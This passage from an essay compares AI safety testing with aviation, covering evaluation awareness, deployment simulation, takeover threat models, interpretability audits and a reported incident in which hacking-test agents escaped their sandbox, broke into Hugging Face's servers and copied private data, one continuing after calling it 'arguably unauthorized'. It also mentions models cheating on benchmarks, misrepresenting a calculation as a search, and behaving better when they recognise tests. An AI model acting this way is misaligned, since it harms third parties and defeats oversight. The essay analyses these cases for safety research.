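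This might also explain part of what peralice found with Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. The added line said the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which also hinted at the test's purpose. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The newer model may be better at recognising the hint, although these figures come from a single task.

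Aircraft makers can use a test that is always too harsh if they know by how much. But a model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look better or worse than it is, and the size of the effect varies from model to model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

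### Replaying 1.3 million conversations

One way to stop a model from recognising a test is to build the test from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a test. The company takes a real conversation with an existing model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An AI grader then checks the new reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using tools. After release, OpenAI measures the same behaviours in real conversations to see how accurate its predictions were.

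The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% for traditional tests built mainly from invented examples. By this measure, the simulated conversations were as convincing as the real ones.

The predictions were useful but imprecise, typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at behaviours whose frequency changed by at least that factor when a new model came out. Where they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests did so in 7.

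The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a trick in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that the simulated tools did not behave enough like the real ones. Over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model.

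Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and websites. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools in coding sessions, and gave it the original files and records of earlier tool use. This raised a measure of realism from 11.6% to 49.5%, on which 50% would mean an AI judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. The replays also contain only what people asked an older model to do. The method is the nearest thing AI has to a representative test, but it covers ordinary use, which a pilot would call the middle of the flight envelope.

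### Bob, the mock dictator

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that every safe test will leave out the condition that matters most. They make this argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period in which no AI could kill everyone, or stop people from correcting it, even if it tried. "After" begins once an AI could do either. Developers can survive their mistakes only Before, so they have to align AI then, and the alignment has to hold in conditions where they have never tested it.

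They compare this to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching him and could still throw him out, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

Bob might disappoint you in two ways. He may have wanted power all along and behaved well in town because he knew it was a trial. This depends on his motives and on his ability to recognise a trial and wait. Or he may be sincere. He ran the town well and expects to run the country well, but he has never faced a rebellion or had an army to use against one, and even he doesn't know what he would do. This second kind of failure requires only a change in conditions, so an AI with no hidden aims could fail in the same way if rules that worked well for small tasks had terrible results once it was running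 much of an economy.

Small steps help in the second case. Bob could run a city and then a province, and people might notice his judgement getting worse as the job grew, just as engineers notice a wing's vibration lasting longer as the speed rises. But if Bob is only waiting, every promotion goes well until one makes him impossible to remove.

A tester might try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled, and that the AI that matters will have real options and understand them in detail. That AI may also be a successor designed by other AIs, with internals unlike those researchers have studied. Applying earlier findings to it would then depend on an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable.

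However, engineers have succeeded at things they could not fully rehearse. In May 1969 Apollo 10 took a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back up. Two months later Apollo 11 landed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with space probes, but they think this takes a strong theory and that AI lacks one. NASA could calculate its engines' thrust and the Moon's gravity. Downer argues that aviation managed with less theory because it had a long service record. Developers currently have neither a strong theory nor a service record for an AI that could overpower everyone.

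The argument's division of history into Before and After is more open to question. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually, with many systems keeping one another in check. In that case, AIs would have chances to take a little power long before any could take all of it, and a badly aligned one might try too early and give itself away. This is a reason for hope, because not every AI with bad motives would be as patient as Bob. But gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because at some point AI systems could win a conflict with people, and all the earlier evidence would come from systems too weak to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a plan for AIs to police one another would also have to work the first time it mattered.

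### Fifty tests and a look inside

Developers know more about an AI than anyone could know about Bob, and they can test it far more often than anyone can test an aircraft. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or treacherous. Suppose also that a trustworthy model always passes a certain kind of test, while a treacherous one passes 20% of the time if it believes its opportunity to misbehave is real. If the model would believe this, one pass raises the developer's confidence that it is trustworthy from 50% to 83%.

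Now suppose a treacherous model detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, and passes the others 20% of the time. It passes 92% of tests overall (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), so one pass raises confidence only from 50% to 52%. But the developer can easily run 50 different tests. The chance that a treacherous model passes them all is 0.92^50, or about 1.5%, so 50 passes would raise confidence to more than 98%.

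This works only if each test has its own chance of fooling the model. If the model can recognize all 50 by the same clue, such as the lack of any realistic way to seize power, the developer learns almost nothing from the other 49. Backup engines have the same limitation, since they add little safety if a single fault can stop them all.

A developer can also copy a model exactly, which no manufacturer can do with an aircraft. If a model misbehaves, researchers can rerun it from just before that point a thousand times, changing one sentence of the prompt at a time. This makes finding the cause much easier than it was with the Comet. But the rerun is exact only if they have saved everything that affected the model, and a live website, for example, may have changed since.

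The third advantage is that researchers can examine a model's internals, much as mechanics use ultrasound to find cracks inside metal. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. One simple method is to record these numbers while the model reads test prompts and real ones, and subtract the averages:

d = average(test) − average(real)

If the model's internal activity moves in direction d, the model may have recognised a test, even if it never writes this down. Researchers can also push the activity the other way during a test, hoping the model will act as it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six models it studied.

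In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when they then adjusted the model's internal activity, it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Anthropic also used internal adjustments to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to mention testing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model then misbehaved more in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

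This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because researchers may not need a perfectly realistic test if they can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. But Hua's team had trained their model to behave differently in tests and in deployment, so they knew what behaviour the adjustment should produce. Nobody knows how an ordinary model would act if it had a real chance to take over, so nobody can check whether the adjustment has reproduced that behaviour.

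Anthropic now uses internal evidence when it audits its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked evaluation awareness to a specific choice the model made in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An airline in that position would know that many of its turbine blades had cracks, but not how long the cracks were.

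*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI expected.

For faults that show up in ordinary use, cheap tests and exact copies may more than make up for the lack of a test flight. For an AI that could take over, developers would have to rely much more on examining its internals, and they would need to know that their methods work. Aircraft engineers can check an ultrasound reading by cutting the part open. AI researchers can do something similar by planting a fault and seeing whether others find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to it failed. *A Model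 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes another model with a planted trait. This model gives a detectable sign when it recognises a test, but has learned not to mention that recognition in its reasoning. So far, though, researchers have planted such faults only in models that could not have taken over.

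## Can an AI failure be kept small enough to learn from?

Developers will find some faults only when a system fails in use, because no set of tests catches everything. The Comet and the Boeing 787's batteries had both passed their tests before they failed in service. The aviation industry could learn from such failures because even the worst outcome was limited, and people survived to try again.

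A plane crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground, and the worst accident so far killed 583. The wreck stays where it fell, so investigators can collect it, even from the seabed. Regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, as they did with the 737 MAX after its second crash. Only some AI failures are limited in these ways.

| What fails | How far can the damage spread? | Does the evidence survive? | Can anyone stop every copy? |
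|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner | To the people on board and some on the ground | Usually | Yes, regulators can ground the fleet |
| A chatbot that gives a wrong answer | Usually to one user at a time, though many users may get the same answer | Usually in the company's records, if somebody notices the error | Yes, if the company hosts the model |
| An agent that can use tools | As far as its permissions allow, or further if it gets round them | In its logs, unless it tampers with them | Usually, if somebody notices in time |
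| A model that anyone can download | Depends on the model's abilities and on what people do with it | Scattered across private computers | No |
| A superintelligence with goals of its own | No known limit | Perhaps, but there may be nobody left to study it | Only if it can't prevent this |

Most honest mistakes by AI probably belong near the top of the table. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that there are few settings where a handful of actions could cause severe harm without anyone intending it, and that developers could simply keep AI out of them. As an exception, it gives the example of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Such organisms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If scientists had not already warned of the danger, an AI could have helped create them without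 understanding it.

### The chance of surviving a hundred failures

Suppose each serious AI failure has a chance p of being unrecoverable, meaning nobody can repair the system and try again. If the failures are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that a serious failure is unrecoverable | Chance of surviving 100 failures |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
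| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured p, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. In his reply to Tegmark, reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun rules out slight errors wiping out humanity, which in effect sets p at zero.

The chance that an aircraft accident ends aviation for good can be treated as zero. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents, and none of them threatened the industry's ability to learn from it. If each had carried a 1% chance of ending aviation, the chance of aviation surviving them all would have been about 1 in 650.

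The risk can also change from one failure to the next, depending on whether repairs keep up with capability. If developers learn enough from each failure to make p 2% smaller the next time, so that 1% becomes 0.98%, the chance of surviving all 100 failures rises from 37% to about 65%. If AI becomes more powerful between failures and p grows by 2% each time, the chance falls to about 4%.

### The first critical attempt

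Yudkowsky thinks p is close to 100% for an AI that could take over. He and Soares therefore argue, in their Before and After comparison, that the first attempt to keep such a system under control would have to succeed.

In 2022, Paul Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed. People sometimes confuse this with the claim that developers can learn nothing useful beforehand, but he thought experiments on weaker systems could teach researchers a lot about alignment. He worried that nothing forces a company to learn those lessons before it builds the more powerful system.

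LeCun replies that nobody would take such a gamble, just as nobody would have put a thousand passengers on an untested transatlantic jet. He also denies that there will be one decisive launch. In a May 2024 post quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*, he wrote that the emergence of superintelligence "is not going to be an event." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument: people will have many chances to step in before a catastrophe.

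A checkpoint is useful only if people can see the danger and are willing to stop. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* records LeCun's 2023 argument with Yudkowsky. In the discussion under it, one reader suggested that the two men really disagreed about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop if it found no good way to make AI safe. The reader thought the amount of warning was the better question for technical experts, since most people already doubt that companies can be trusted to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI had both a warning and a chance to stop.

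### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could hack, based on 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, left the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into other companies' systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

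The agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging, and some of them copied private test material into a public dataset. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network, where they had earlier caused an outage. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named.

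Most of the agents already had the answer the test asked for, but believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents that were supposed to be working separately. The managers who dealt with the outage in early July did not know how significant this was and let testing resume. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and the company took another day to connect it to the break-in.

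OpenAI then stopped the tests and locked away the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the hole the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It also changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, its first such pause for safety reasons. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Forlini reports that the new safeguards add about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions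 from agents with no authority to give them. It is too early to say whether this has worked, though AISI's September results for GPT-6 Astra were not encouraging.

### Preventable, or a test that left its range?

LeCun blames poor engineering, and told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

There is good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the incident. Outside researchers described the intrusion as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to the tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Giving the model the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers.

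LeCun's claim that the agents only did what OpenAI asked is weaker. The company had asked them to solve hacking problems inside a closed environment, and it says no human directed the dangerous actions. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. Others saw what was happening and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. If the agents had only been following instructions, clearer instructions and a stronger sandbox would fix the problem completely. But if training has taught them to look for ways around obstacles, more capable agents will search the next sandbox more thoroughly.

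LeCun's critics see the incident as a test that was not contained. Aircraft makers prefer to test over water or empty land, but OpenAI's test harmed companies that had not agreed to take part, and one of them announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. LeCun's promise that nobody would deploy an unsafe system also does not cover this case, because OpenAI had not deployed the system. An agent that can reach the internet can do damage while its developer is still finding out whether it is safe.

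The incident was preventable, which also weakens LeCun's argument, because he assumes that the people in charge will be careful. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes New York Times reporting that two employees had told senior executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to get the models out on time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, agrees with LeCun that the agents did what they were programmed to do, and concludes that OpenAI should replace its management.

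Still, this failure was limited. Nobody died, and within about six weeks the companies had recovered and OpenAI had changed its methods. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. They were also mostly looking for answers to a test, which limited the damage. The same access would have been much more dangerous if the agents had been trying to copy themselves or stay running.

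### The doomed climber

If small failures are so instructive, preventing them could be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this idea to an extreme in "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025).

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually, so it is kinder to refuse. She will break a few bones instead of dying. The philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI:

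1. A serious safety failure will occur. They define this as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of the first failure.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make matters worse.

The conclusion is that we should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the argument appears sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion. They ask which premise is wrong.

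Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, which is an optimist's reason for denying that failure is certain. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes great precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and later lapses would involve more powerful systems.

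A second reply is that we could limit the damage from a failure, as a safety net would if the climber fell. They answer that damage control relies on the same fallible people, and that no measure can undo deaths. They make an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up and also give her something to grab when she slips.

The reply closest to the aviation analogy is that people learn from failures. A bad fall might teach the climber more than a mild one, so a worse first fall could make later climbs safer. The philosophers respond that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This overlooks that a climber who has learned something is no longer certain to fall in the same way. They also admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough fall would end all climbing.

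The argument is weakest where it assumes that failure is certain. A safety measure that would make the first failure 100 times as damaging is still worthwhile if it makes that failure more than 100 times less likely. Aircraft safety measures can easily meet this standard because the number of people on board limits how much worse a crash can get. Cappelen and colleagues accept that maintenance checklists may have encouraged airlines to use larger aircraft, but think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this. They would worry more about a vehicle that carried millions of people. If the damage from an AI failure has no upper limit, no fixed reduction in its probability is certain to be enough.

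The argument also treats every safety measure like chalk, which lets a climber get higher before falling. In an online discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that this overlooks a halt, the measure Yudkowsky wants most. A halt would leave the climber at four feet. The argument works much better against measures that hide small failures without removing their cause, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did. It would also apply to a company that did the same thing on purpose to make a model look ready for release.

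### Smaller steps

A March 2026 proposal starts from the premise that every plan for controlling a superhuman AI will include a step nobody has been able to test, and it aims to make each of those steps as small as possible. It treats whether repeated refinement will work as something people can change, though they often discuss it as if it were already settled. They can look for safety methods that are more likely to carry over to the next system, and keep that system closer to the last one they understood.

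LeCun also wants developers to proceed in small steps, but he expects them to do so as a normal part of engineering. According to the proposal, they won't unless political and commercial competition eases considerably.

By METR's figures, the length of the tasks AI models can complete triples in six months. A developer that released a model every month instead of every six months would cut the increase between releases to about 21%, but would have only a month to study each model. It can't take small steps and also have time to learn from each one unless progress slows down.

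*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts this trade-off into a mathematical model. At any moment, the risk of catastrophe is:

risk = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running systems at the present level of capability, k × pace is the extra danger from moving quickly to a higher level, and S is what safety research has learned so far. Halving the pace halves the extra danger each month but doubles the number of months needed to reach a given level. If S stayed constant, the total extra danger would therefore be the same, and people would be exposed to h for longer. In this model, going slowly is safer only if researchers use the time to learn. If one large jump in capability is more dangerous than several small ones with the same total, as the March proposal assumes, small steps have a further advantage that the formula leaves out.

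The model's calibration assumes that a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. It also shows that waiting can be dangerous, because a 1% monthly chance of a catastrophe adds up to about 11% over a year even if capability does not increase.

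*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* describes what one careful step might involve. Its example is an AI called Yunna, who is about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Her developers have trained her to accept correction, though imperfectly. They can read her thoughts, control how many copies are running, and set traps to see how she behaves when she believes nobody is watching. The author asks whether they could gradually make her accept correction reliably.

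The author roughly guesses the chance of disaster to be 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what the developers are aiming for. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The author thinks the attempt would be reckless, but 11% is well above the zero that the author takes John Wentworth to be defending. Wentworth replied that training rewards Yunna for sounding as if she searches her own mind for faults, which may be easier to learn than actually searching.

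### When no single step fails

Small steps protect people only if something visibly goes wrong before it is too late to turn back. AI could take over more and more of society's work without any one step looking like a mistake. A company might let an agent draft its purchase orders, then approve small ones, then choose the suppliers. Each change could follow a successful trial and save money. After ten years, the company and its competitors may have nobody left who knows how to do the purchasing.

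Aviation has had a mild version of this problem. In June 2009, the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 iced over above the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Autopilots had made flying much safer overall, but they also left pilots with less practice for the rare occasions when the automation disconnected. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. It could find and address the problem because there was a crash to investigate and there were still pilots who could teach the skill.

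LeCun's prediction that superintelligence will not arrive as an event makes this problem harder for him. If there is no launch day, there is no obvious day for anyone to refuse to launch. According to Entrepreneur, he told an Nvidia conference in 2025 that people will be the "boss" of a superintelligent staff. But a boss who can't do the staff's work, check it or manage without it has little control over them, even if they have no wish to rebel. Yudkowsky's idea of a first critical attempt doesn't fit this case very well either, because nobody could say afterwards which attempt was the critical one.

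*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most serious AI failure may be a gradual loss of people's ability to notice, challenge and correct errors. It says dangerous industries stay safe because people in them can report mistakes, dispute decisions and recover. It recommends that safety reviews assess whether an AI system strengthens or weakens that ability in the organisation that uses it. A review at a hospital, for example, might check whether doctors still overrule the system when it is wrong.

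Slow change at least gives people time to react. But they had decades to react to leaded petrol, and its makers delayed a ban for most of that time.

### Resilience

The best-known case for concentrating on recovery is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because companies and public bodies adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea for policy.

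Since nobody can predict which AI risks will be serious, they want governments to prepare society to withstand many kinds of harm, an approach they call resilience. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, for example, email filters and web browsers may stop more of them than the AI model, which often can't distinguish fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. They also favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They are wary of policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because a fault at one of those companies could then affect everyone.

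Hugging Face's recovery is a small example of resilience. The company could shut the intruder out and rebuild its machines without knowing whose agents had attacked it or why. The same defences would help against human criminals, so they are worth having whether or not LeCun is right about superintelligence.

Resilience can also keep more failures small. A power company that can still run its grid by hand can switch off a faulty AI, whereas one that has lost the skill may have to leave the AI running. Maintaining that skill is expensive and hard to justify in years when nothing goes wrong.

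The weak point is the assumption that AI will spread slowly. Caution in hospitals and power companies doesn't slow down the AI laboratories, which already let agents do much of their work. The July incident began there. Resilience also depends on people still being free to respond. It can make a takeover harder by leaving fewer systems easy to capture, but people could not recover if an AI did gain lasting control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this outcome is too speculative to guide policy, while Yudkowsky thinks it is the likely result of continuing as we are.
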